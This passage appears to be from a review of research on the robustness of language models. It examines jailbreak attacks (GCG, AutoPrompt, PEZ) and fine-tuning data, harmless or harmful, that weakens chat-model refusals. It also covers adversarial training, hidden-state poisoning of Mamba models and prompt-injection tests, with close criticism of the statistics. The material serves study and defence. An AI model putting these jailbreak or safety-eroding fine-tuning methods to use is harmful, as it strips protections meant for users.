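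Developers often enlarge a dataset by adding automatically edited copies of its texts, for instance with words deleted, synonyms swapped in or typos added. Some of these edits change the meaning, so the old label no longer fits. In *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking*, Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2024) had fifteen students use an inspection tool to pick out edited texts whose labels were still right. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on each student's selection, attacked each resulting model 100 times with DeepWordBug, and compared it with a BERT fine-tuned on randomly chosen edited texts.

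On tweets that may contain hate speech, the attack success rate fell from 50% with random texts to an average of 34% with inspected ones, and all seven students' selections did better than the random one. On film reviews it fell only from 61% to 59%, and four of eight selections did better than the random one. A rate based on 100 attacks has a standard error of about 5 points, and all the selections for a task are compared with the same random baseline, so part of the 16-point difference on tweets could come from a baseline rate that was high by chance.

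Better labels may explain only part of the result. Eleven students accepted texts in batches and could group the texts by type of edit. If they kept more of the texts with typos, which rarely change the meaning, BERT would have trained on more of the character edits that DeepWordBug makes. A comparison with a random sample containing the same mix of edits would have separated the two explanations.

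### One chat model and six datasets

Qi and colleagues began this work on chat models in 2023, when they showed that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, and both models then gave more harmful replies on average, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues searched such datasets for the examples responsible and found that those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most.

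*Accidental Vulnerability*, by Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), compares whole datasets. In separate runs, Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta, on Alpaca, three specialised datasets and two collections of harmful requests with compliant answers. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They stopped each run when the loss reached 1.3 to make the amount of training comparable.

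They then attacked each model with three automated jailbreak programs (GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ), allowing five attempts per prompt. A classifier judged the replies. They also sent 400 harmful requests without any attack. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average of attacks | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 13.8 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 17.0 |
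| Alpaca | 52,002 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 15.0 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Legal | 500 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| LAT-Harmful | 4,948 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 57.0 |
| CB-Harmful | 4,994 | 56.3 | 70.0 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 62.3 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on specialised data, particularly on law and cybersecurity, makes the model more vulnerable, but their evidence is thin. Based on their breakdown by type of request, they appear to have attacked each model with only 80 prompts, so the 5-point rise in GCG's success rate amounts to four prompts. Against the legal model, GCG succeeded on three more copyright prompts (most of which ask for song lyrics or passages from books) and two more prompts about manipulation, but on one fewer about cybercrime.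 Over all three attacks, the legal and cybersecurity models each failed 52 of 240 times, compared with 45 for the original model and 49 for the one trained on Alpaca.

With 80 prompts, a success rate near 20% has a standard error of over 4 percentage points. Using the same prompts for every model removes some of this error, but not the chance variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't report. On the 400 plain requests, fine-tuning on any of the four harmless datasets changed the success rate by at most 0.75 points, or three requests.

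The two harmful datasets had a much larger effect, with 102 and 148 successes out of 240. Pandey and colleagues repeated the PEZ attack on Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 7B, two other openly available chat models. Harmful data raised the success rate on these models by 18 to 31 points, and no other dataset raised it by more than 1.2 points. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large on three models.

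This finding reflects the model's willingness to refuse more than its resistance to jailbreaks. The model trained on LAT-Harmful complied with 57% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, more than the 42.5% average under attack, although the attacks used a smaller set of prompts. Both harmful datasets also train the behaviour that the test measures. They show how far extreme data can move a model, but they are weak evidence about the effect of choosing between two ordinary datasets.

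### Thirteen features of six datasets

Pandey and colleagues correlated 13 features of each dataset with the attack success rate, and six of the correlations were statistically significant. Success rates were higher for datasets with longer answers (rank correlation 0.714), more toxic prompts (0.708), more toxic answers (0.701) and more varied words in the prompts (0.613). They were lower for datasets with more positive prompts (−0.664) and more varied words in the answers (−0.714).

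The reported p-values are too small for six datasets. The usual test of a correlation ρ between n pairs of values calculates

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The paper reports p = 0.000873 for ρ = 0.714, which fits n = 18 (t = 4.08). With n = 6, t is 2.04 and p is about 0.11. The 18 values are presumably the results of three attacks on each of six models. But the three results for one dataset come from the same fine-tuned model and share the same feature values, so counting them as three datasets is Hurlbert's false replication again. With six datasets, none of the 13 correlations is significant.

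The features also vary together, a problem that more data points would not have solved. Answers in the two harmful datasets average 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 45 to 65 in Alpaca and the engineering and legal sets. The harmful datasets' prompts are also many times more toxic, and their answers are less varied, probably in part because longer texts repeat more words. Any feature that sets these two datasets apart from the rest will correlate with the success rate, whether or not it affects that rate. A fair test of answer length would need long and short answers to the same harmless questions.

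Dataset size also varies, from 476 examples in the cybersecurity data to 52,002 in Alpaca, and stopping training at equal loss doesn't show how much each model learned. Pandey and colleagues report checkpoints up to step 500, with two examples per step. If training ended there, each model saw 1,000 examples, which is about two passes through the cybersecurity data but less than 2% of Alpaca.

### Mediation analysis and a test by removal

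In their mediation analysis, Pandey and colleagues split the effect of a cause T on an outcome Y into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate variable M, and a direct part. T was a dataset feature, such as the toxicity of the prompts. M was the distance the model's internal state moved during 50 training steps, and Y was the success rate of an attack on the partly trained model. They define the direct effect as

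E[Y | do(T = t, M = m)] − E[Y | do(T = t′, M = m)],

where "do" means that someone sets a variable to a value instead of just observing it. The direct effect is therefore the change in Y when T changes and M stays the same.

Nearly all of the estimated effect was indirect for toxic prompts (0.82 out of 0.88) and direct for toxic answers (0.84 out of 0.94). Pandey and colleagues say the second result clarifies the link between harmful answers and successful attacks, but the direct effect for toxic answers has a p-value of 0.588, so the data are consistent with no direct effect.

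No one set the toxicity of these datasets experimentally, and harmful content confounds the estimates because it makes the wording more toxic, moves the model further from its starting point and teaches it to comply with harmful requests.

The outcome was also a poor measure of the large effect in the main experiment. It was the success rate of an attack that alters the model's input embeddings directly, and that rate was already 62.5% before any fine-tuning. Averaged over the ten checkpoints, the rate was 69% to 70% for the two harmful datasets and 61% to 66% for the others.

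In a separate experiment, Pandey and colleagues ranked the examples in the cybersecurity and CB-Harmful datasets by one feature at a time, removed the top or bottom 20%, fine-tuned the model again and repeated the attack. They report that the attack success rate fell by 5.56% for cybersecurity. For CB-Harmful, the largest falls were 14.89% when they selected examples by prompt sentiment and 8.51% when they selected by answer length.

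These percentages are probably relative changes in the number of prompts on which PEZ succeeded, which was 18 against the cybersecurity model and 47 against the CB-Harmful model. One prompt out of 18 is 5.56%, seven out of 47 is 14.89%, and four out of 47 is 8.51%. If so, the improvement for cybersecurity is a single prompt. Pandey and colleagues also don't describe a control that removed a random 20% of the data, so even the fall of seven prompts might be due to a smaller dataset or to chance. The experiment is worth repeating with several seeds and a few hundred prompts.

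### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Other experiments have found much larger effects from harmless data. In *SafeTune* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions hardly changed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, substantially damaged Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Pandey and colleagues used, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attack success rates rose for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on mathematics, film reviews or computer code.

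Pandey and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the attack success rate by only 1.6 percentage points. One plausible reason is that they trained on few examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues trained two models for five passes over 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, and both models complied with substantially more harmful requests in every case. Counting repeats, each run used over 70,000 examples, perhaps 70 times as many as Pandey and colleagues used. The models, requests and judges also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

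Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the content of the data matters or just the process of fine-tuning. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, had Llama 3.2 1B write new answers, and fine-tuned the same model on them. With five seeds for each version, this reduced safety far less than training on the original answers did, and a single pass over the Dolly questions with the new answers made the model slightly safer. The questions and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the answers. Training on unfamiliar answers seems to weaken refusals, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the answers' content from that of their style.

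The wording of fine-tuning data can matter as much as its subject. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) and a set of harmless answers fixed while varying the wording of the training questions. Attack success rates ranged from 5% to 69%. The researchers designed the wording to weaken refusals and ran one seed per version. They describe the damage from ordinary harmless data in their setting as "comparatively modest".

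Datasets from the same field, such as medicine, can affect safety differently, so the field alone doesn't predict the result. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) reports that versions of two Qwen3 models fine-tuned for medicine had lower safety scores than the originals. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made one family of models safer and three others less safe. Different developers produced these families with their own data and methods, so the cause of the difference is unclear from this comparison.

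Several of these studies count refusals rather than harmful replies. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests both ways, and the two scores disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of the disagreements, the reply contained no recognisable refusal but a safety classifier still rated it harmless. Small models often produce such replies. One of the models Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned responded to a request for insults with a vague remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as compliance. A 30-point fall in refusals may therefore mean that harmful replies rose by less than 30 points.

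*DataShield* reports that models become more compliant in general after harmless fine-tuning but still recognise harmful requests, so the fall in refusals doesn't seem to come from a loss of knowledge about harm. This fits the experiment with self-written answers, since training a model on its own answers should do little to change how it responds.

### Similarity to the safety training data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that the damage depends on how closely the new data resemble the examples from which the model learned to refuse. Meta has not published the safety data for its chat models, so the researchers trained their own chat models from the base version of Llama 2. They taught it to follow instructions and added refusals to harmful requests from a pool of about 7,700. They used either the whole pool or a subset,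 which contained the refusals whose internal representations were most similar to those of the later fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, or a random selection.

Each model was then fine-tuned on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the share of harmful replies to a fixed set of harmful requests after fine-tuning on subsets of 5,000 examples.

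| Model and fine-tuning data | No safety data | Most similar | Random | Least similar | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 55.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 55.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 49.7% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 85.0% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

In every row, the model with the most similar safety data gave more harmful replies than the model with the least similar. This also held for subsets of 1,000, and the eight gaps range from 3 to 10 points. The percentages imply about 300 test requests, so each rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points. A single 5-point gap would be weak evidence, but eight gaps in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

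One exception to this pattern came when Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on 100 harmful examples instead. The version with 5,000 similar refusals gave harmful replies 67.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the version with dissimilar ones. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Using the whole pool instead of none lowered the rate of harmful replies by 12 to 32 percentage points.

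Similarity depends on what the model learned earlier as well as on the fine-tuning dataset, so the same dataset can be fairly safe for one model and damaging for another. The last column of the table shows such a difference between two models that had the same safety data. The rate of harmful replies was 2.7 points lower with SAMSum than with Alpaca on the 7B model, but 15.3 points higher on the 13B model. Testing only one of these models would have given a misleading ranking of the two datasets.

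## Experiments that change the model and keep the data

The ranking of Alpaca and SAMSum reversed between the two Llama 2 models, so model size may change the effect of the data, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten sizes of one model and up to five of another on the same datasets, then attacked the fine-tuned models. Other researchers have kept the pretrained model fixed and changed how they fine-tuned it, or pretrained models with different kinds of layers on the same text.

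### Ten sizes of one model

This study mainly uses Pythia, a family of ten openly available language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers pretrained them all in the same way on the Pile, a public collection of about 300 billion tokens. The models differ in depth and width but not in pretraining data, so comparing them tests the effect of architecture in the strict sense.

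Qwen2.5, the second family, is less suitable for this purpose. Its developers have not released the training text. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, so a difference between a small and a large Qwen2.5 model could come from pretraining.

For each of six classification tasks, Howe and colleagues gave the models a new output layer and trained them for three passes over the same 20,000 examples, with at least three seeds. Then they ran attacks that add a short string of tokens to the end of a text. GCG, the strongest, uses the model's own parameters to choose the tokens. BEAST uses a small second model to build its string, and a baseline attack picks tokens at random. The added text is unrelated to the task, so the true label should stay the same.

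On film reviews, GCG's median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% against the largest. On spam detection, however, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than the one with 124 million. Size seemed to make no difference on a task that compares the lengths of two words.

Howe and colleagues let GCG run for ten steps on some tasks and two on others, to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%. Differences in success rate between tasks therefore partly reflect the attack's strength. A fairer comparison between tasks is how quickly the success rate grows as the attacker spends more computation. Howe and colleagues describe this growth with

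$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

where ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computation spent on attacking one text, as a share of what it cost to pretrain the model. They fitted a and b separately for each model size. A lower a means that the attacker gains less from extra computation. If a is 1, ten times as much computation raises a success rate of 10% to 53%. If a is 0.58, the same increase raises it to only 30%.

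The table shows how *a* changed under GCG with each tenfold increase in the size of the Pythia models. R² is the share of the variation in *a* that model size explains, and the accuracies are the lowest Howe and colleagues recorded without an attack.

| Task | Accuracy, smallest model | Accuracy, largest model | Change in a per tenfold size | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 86.1% | 95.5% | −0.42 | 0.78 |
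| Which of two chats is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Which of two chats is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Email: spam or not | 98.0% | 99.0% | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Whether two passwords match | 99.5% | 99.5% | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | +0.07 | 0.02 |

Model size clearly affects robustness on two tasks and has almost no effect on three. This suggests that the effect of size depends on the training dataset, although the test texts also differ between tasks and could be the cause. Ordinary accuracy doesn't predict where size helps. When the task was to choose the more helpful chat, the largest model was no more accurate than the smallest, but extra computation helped attackers much less against the largest model.

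The effect of size also depends on the attack. On spam detection with Pythia, the change in a was −0.08 under GCG but +0.14 under BEAST. With Qwen2.5, the change had opposite signs under the two attacks on both tasks that Howe and colleagues analysed this way, but these estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only four or five model sizes. Success rates also differed less between sizes of Qwen2.5 than of Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and they suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

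### Size compared with chance in pretraining

Each Pythia model in these experiments comes from a single pretraining run, so the fine-tuning seeds capture only part of the chance variation. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, a July 2024 version of the study, Howe, Zajac and colleagues measured another part by also fine-tuning copies of the models that Pythia's developers had saved during the last tenth of pretraining. Separately, they varied the seed for the new output layer's starting values.

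Changing the seed and changing the saved copy both caused considerable variation in robustness, and the saved copy caused more. This variation was at least as large as the effect of a tenfold change in model size. In the 2025 study, the fall of at least 80 points on film reviews over a 1,500-fold range of sizes averages about 25 points per tenfold increase.

A model saved slightly earlier in training has the same architecture and has seen nearly the same text. If its robustness can differ this much, the uneven results on spam detection may be due more to chance than to model size.

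### Adding attacked texts to the training data

Howe and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning data of every model through adversarial training. In each round, they attacked some of the training texts, added 200 of the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and the original data. They made the attack stronger with each round.

After five rounds, which used only 1,000 attacked texts, GCG's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the success rate below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total, because each round required more.

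These changes in the data had as much effect as a very large change in model size. According to the 2024 version, a small model with adversarial training is more robust than a large one without it. But this is an extreme case of a data effect, much like fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers, because the added texts came from attacks on the model itself and the test used the same kind of attack.

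When the attacker inserted the tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of the robustness they had gained from training on attacked texts, and smaller ones often kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack. The robustness gained from training therefore depended partly on where the tokens appeared.

The two versions of the study differ on whether training against random tokens protects larger models better against GCG. In the 2024 version, models with more than 100 million parameters gained strong protection, with GCG succeeding less than 25% of the time after four rounds, while smaller ones gained little. In the 2025 version, the smaller models gained more, although GCG still succeeded against them up to three-quarters of the time. The training procedure changed between versions, so the effect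 of size seems to depend on details of the method.

### The cost of attack and defence

Howe and colleagues found that, for a given model size, attackers gain more from extra computation than defenders do. If a developer doubles the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker can keep a success rate of 2% by less than doubling their own. The attacker's advantage shrinks as models get larger. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it, but this extrapolates from models with at most 6.7 billion parameters. The study also compares the computation used to attack a single text with that used for training, which the developer does only once.

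Each query to a larger model takes more computation, so a comparison of model sizes has to specify whether the attacker gets the same number of steps or the same amount of computation. With equal computation, the attacker can take fewer steps against the larger model, so that model has an advantage even if each step is just as likely to succeed against it.

Howe and colleagues found that size had a more regular effect on robustness to jailbreaks. They attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with GCG, counting only harmful requests that a model had refused before the attack, and each larger model was more robust than the last. They attribute this to safety training, from which larger models may learn more efficiently. If so, the advantage comes from size and data together, and the public results can't separate their effects because the developers haven't released the safety data. *Risk Under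 Pressure* (2026) tested three of the same chat models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on another set of harmful requests and found that the benefit of size varied with the type of attack.

### Two ways to fine-tune the same model

In the notation R(f, D, D*; A, s), the classifier f_D depends on the pretrained model, the dataset, and the method the developer uses to adapt the model to the dataset. Two earlier studies show that the adaptation method can affect robustness even when the model and the dataset stay the same.

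*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to fine-tune RoBERTa. The standard way adds new output layers with random starting values and trains the whole network to choose a label. The alternative adds a phrase with a blank to the input, such as "the movie is ___", and trains the whole network to fill the blank with a word that stands for the right label. RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words during pretraining, so this method needs no new layers. To classify a text, Raman and colleagues averaged the model's scores over four such phrases.

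They attacked each classifier on 1,000 test texts and averaged the results over three seeds. The table shows the TextFooler results, with attack success rates calculated from the accuracies.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack, new layers | Accuracy under attack, phrases | Attack success rate, new layers | Attack success rate, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 28.2% | 42.9% | 65% | 48% |
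| Film reviews | 40.2% | 46.9% | 57% | 50% |
| News topics | 42.9% | 51.5% | 55% | 45% |

Changing the method lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 17 points. Changing the dataset, along with its test texts, changed the rate by at most 10 points when the method used new layers and at most 5 when it used phrases. The method therefore mattered at least as much as the dataset in this experiment. Ordinary accuracy barely changed between methods on reviews and news and rose by 1.4 points on the questions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either method.

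On all three datasets, the phrases without adversarial training gave better accuracy under attack than standard fine-tuning with it. Combining the phrases with adversarial training worked best, raising accuracy under attack on the yes-or-no questions to 52.2%.

Part of the gain came from averaging over four phrases. With only one phrase, accuracy under attack on the yes-or-no questions was 35.9%, about halfway between the standard method's 28.2% and the 42.9% reached with four. Raman and colleagues tested several explanations for the rest. Adding random new parameters to the phrase method sharply reduced its robustness, and removing one of the random layers from the standard method improved it. Without pretraining, the two methods were about equally robust. Unrelated names such as "jack" and "jill" worked about as well as answer words that described the labels. These results suggest that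 the standard method makes poor use of what the model learned in pretraining, because the new task differs from the pretraining task and the new layers start from random values.

Dong, Luu and colleagues argued in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that adversarial training works less well than it should on pretrained models because the models forget general language features during fine-tuning. Their method, which encourages the model to retain these features, improved robustness to word swaps on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

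The ten Pythia models also had new output layers with random starting values. Model size might have affected robustness differently if Howe and colleagues had used fill-in-the-blank phrases instead of new output layers, but they didn't test this. A comparison of two pretrained models should at least use the same method for both, and preferably include a second method to check that the ranking holds.

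### Pretraining different architectures on the same text

Architectures differ in how information moves between tokens as well as in size. BERT, Pythia and most chat models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token incorporate information directly from other tokens. A state-space model such as Mamba processes the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, as older recurrent networks did. Released models usually differ in pretraining too, even when both are transformers, as BERT and ELECTRA are. Testing the effect of layer type alone therefore requires new models pretrained on the same text, with the same tokenizer and training objective, several random seeds, and equally careful tuning.

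Antoun and colleagues met some of these conditions when they compared ModernBERT, DeBERTaV3 and RoBERTa models trained on the same French text. On a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, DeBERTaV3 scored 84.8%, ModernBERT 83.3% and RoBERTa 81.8%. A second ModernBERT, pretrained on a larger and more carefully filtered collection, scored 83.7%. Changing the pretraining text changed ModernBERT's score by 0.4 points, compared with a gap of up to 3 points between models trained on the same text.

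But architecture doesn't account for all of the 3 points, because the models were also trained differently. DeBERTaV3 learned to detect replaced words and went through the data once, while ModernBERT learned to fill in hidden words and went through it about three times. The two pretraining datasets were also similar, both consisting largely of French web text, so 0.4 points probably underestimates how much pretraining data can matter.

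Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, controlled the training more tightly. They pretrained Pythia transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a modern recurrent design), using six seeds each. For each seed, the three designs saw the same passages at the same steps, with the same tokenizer. The models had 130 to 169 million parameters, slightly more than BERT-base. After the first 80 steps, any two models' probabilities for words in ordinary sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across designs.

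This similarity on ordinary text doesn't imply similar robustness, because an attacker looks for the unusual inputs on which a model fails. Michaelov and colleagues have released all 18 models, which would be suitable for testing data and architecture together. An experimenter could fine-tune each model on two datasets, attack every classifier on the same texts, and estimate the uncertainty with the multi-bootstrap. The models are weak by current standards because each was trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the results might not hold for better ones. Michaelov and colleagues also used nine additional pretraining runs of each Pythia model up to 410 million parameters. Repeating the attacks by Howe and colleagues on the models from these runs would show how much of the unevenness across sizes is due to chance.

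Small experiments can also miss real differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that with careful tuning, most architectures score almost the same at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. To test whether more training changes this, Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Models of the same size shared the training text, its order, the seed, the tokenizer, and the network depth and width. Each one trained at the two or three learning rates that had worked best for it, so that a poorly tuned baseline wouldn't make a new design look good. The largest runs cost about $100,000 each.

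The main change to the transformers was adding Canon layers, which mix each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it and add less than 0.2% to the number of parameters. With the longer training, Canon layers raised the average score on 13 standard tests by 0.8 to 1.5 points in every setting. Going from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters without them raised the average score by 9.2 points, so size mattered far more here than adding these layers.

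These three studies measured performance on ordinary text and did not attack their models, so they don't show that architectures with similar scores are equally robust. Allen-Zhu found that models with a running summary matched or beat transformers of the same size on the standard tests, but were worse at finding a person's year of birth in 500 tokens of other text. An attacker could exploit such a weakness even if it never lowered a standard score.

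### Mamba and Pythia under attack

In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) compared the robustness of a Mamba model and a Pythia model. Both had 2.8 billion parameters and were pretrained on the Pile, with no fine-tuning.

Their attack targets Mamba's running summary, called the hidden state. In simplified form, the state after token t is

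$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where x_t represents the new token, A_t determines how much of the old state survives, and B_t determines how much of the new token enters. Both depend on the token itself. If each token in a phrase keeps at most a fraction ρ of the old state, then at most ρ^L of it remains after L tokens. A suitable phrase can therefore make Mamba lose most of what it has read. A transformer can still look back at the earlier text through attention.

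In the test, the models read the abstract of a research paper, then a short attack phrase and six other abstracts, and then answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Le Mercier and colleagues score the answers from 0 for guessing to 1 for no errors. Averaged over seven phrases, the attack lowered Mamba's score by 62%, while Pythia's rose by 41%.

These percentages exaggerate the difference. Mamba's accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%, while Pythia's went from about 52% to 53%. Mamba's losses are statistically significant for five of the seven phrases. But Pythia was already close to guessing before the attack, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and its result is weak evidence about whether transformers are robust.

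Le Mercier and colleagues recognised this problem and added SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size that answered every question correctly without the attack and nearly every one with it. But SmolLM3 had different pretraining data and had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so this comparison no longer isolates architecture. Jamba, a much larger fine-tuned model in which seven-eighths of the blocks are Mamba blocks, also got almost everything right with and without the same attack phrases. Le Mercier and colleagues believe its few attention layers may have protected it, but fine-tuning or greater ability could explain the results for both models. A fair comparison with SmolLM3 would need an instruction-tuned Mamba model of similar size, and they know of none that is openly available.

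The mathematics and the significant losses are evidence of a weakness specific to Mamba, but they don't show that state-space models are less robust in general, because this attack was designed around those models' memory. With images, however, *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that a version of Mamba is more robust to attack than transformers.

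Le Mercier and colleagues also measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model processes. They tested Jamba and two Llama chat models, first with plain hidden instructions and then with phrases like those in the first experiment added before the instructions. The phrases raised the success score from 0.49 to 0.74 for Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for the one with 70 billion. Their effect differed more between the two Llama models, which are both transformers, than between Jamba and the smaller Llama. Since all three models also differ in training, the larger effect on Jamba can't be attributed to its architecture from these scores alone.

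## Studies of which inputs are vulnerable whatever the model

An attack can succeed because the model is weak or because the input is easy to attack. If a single word conveys a review's verdict, replacing that word may fool any classifier, whatever its architecture or training data. When a study tests each classifier only on texts from its own training corpus, differences in robustness could come from either the training data or the test texts. To measure how much depends on the input, researchers attack several models using the same inputs and check which inputs are repeatedly vulnerable.

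### The smallest change that works

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, measure how easy a text is to attack by the smallest change that flips a classifier's prediction. They call this property attackability. For text n and classifier k, the smallest change is

$$\hat\delta_n^{(k)} = \min_{x \in \mathcal{A},\ F_k(x) \neq F_k(x_n)} G(x_n, x)$$

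Here x_n is the original text and F_k(x_n) is the label that classifier k gives it. 𝒜 is the set of altered versions that the attack's rules allow, for example only those that replace a word with another of the same part of speech. G is a distance in meaning, usually calculated from sentence embeddings. The formula gives the distance from the original to the closest allowed version that changes the label. An attack program can't try every version, so the distance it finds may be too high.

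A text counts as attackable for a classifier if this distance is below a strict threshold ε_a, and as robust if it is above a more generous threshold ε_r. Many texts are neither. A text is universally attackable for a set of models M if it is attackable for each of them:

$$\mathbf{A}_n^{(M)} = \bigcap_{k:\,F_k \in M} \mathbf{A}_{n,k}, \qquad \text{where } \mathbf{A}_{n,k} \text{ means } \hat\delta_n^{(k)} < \epsilon_a.$$

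A text is universally attackable only if small changes to it make every tested model fail, so adding models can only shorten the list of such texts.

### Predicting weak texts for an unseen model

Raina and Gales fine-tuned BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all of similar size, on film reviews and on tweets labelled with one of six emotions. They used TextFooler to find the attackable texts for BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. They then trained a small network for each of these three models to recognise attackable texts from the model's internal representation, and combined the three networks into one detector.

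They tested the detector on new texts and on ELECTRA, a model not used in training the detector. As a baseline, they flagged the texts on which ELECTRA was least confident. The F1 scores below combine the share of flagged texts that were attackable with the share of attackable texts that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some kinds of text are rarer than others.

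| Texts to find | Reviews: detector | Reviews: confidence | Tweets: detector | Tweets: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on ELECTRA | 0.461 | 0.244 | 0.516 | 0.457 |
| Attackable on all four models | 0.281 | 0.103 | 0.435 | 0.299 |
| Attackable on ELECTRA only | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.055 | 0.062 |

The detector was better at identifying the texts that were attackable for ELECTRA than a method using ELECTRA's own confidence, so some of what makes a text attackable must carry over between pretrained models. The scores were still modest, and neither method could identify the texts that were attackable only for ELECTRA.

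The vulnerability in these results may come partly from the training data rather than from the texts alone, because all four classifiers for each task were fine-tuned on the same dataset. If all four learned from it to rely on the word "dull", reviews containing "dull" would be vulnerable for all of them. A crossed design with Amazon and Yelp reviews would show whether the same texts remain vulnerable when the training data change.

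### Different attacks, different weak texts

The detector failed when Raina and Gales switched the attack from TextFooler to BAE. On reviews, it scored 0.555 at finding universally attackable texts, the same as the two confidence-based methods they tried. Flagging every text would give this score if 38% of the texts were attackable, so the three methods were probably no more useful than that.

Which texts are most vulnerable depends on whether the attack is TextFooler or BAE. When Raina and Gales ranked the texts by the smallest successful change under each attack, the rank correlations between the two orders were only 0.03 to 0.17. They attribute this to how the attacks choose replacement words. TextFooler takes them from a list of words with similar embeddings, while BAE uses words that a language model predicts would fit the sentence. A review may therefore have a damaging replacement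 under one attack and none under the other.

Raina and Gales also ran four attacks, each with its usual limits. Against BERT on film reviews, the success rates were 80.7% for TextFooler, 63.9% for BAE, 78.2% for PWWS and 80.6% for an attack based on a genetic algorithm. At least one of the four succeeded on 96.1% of the reviews. They conclude that different attacks work on different texts.

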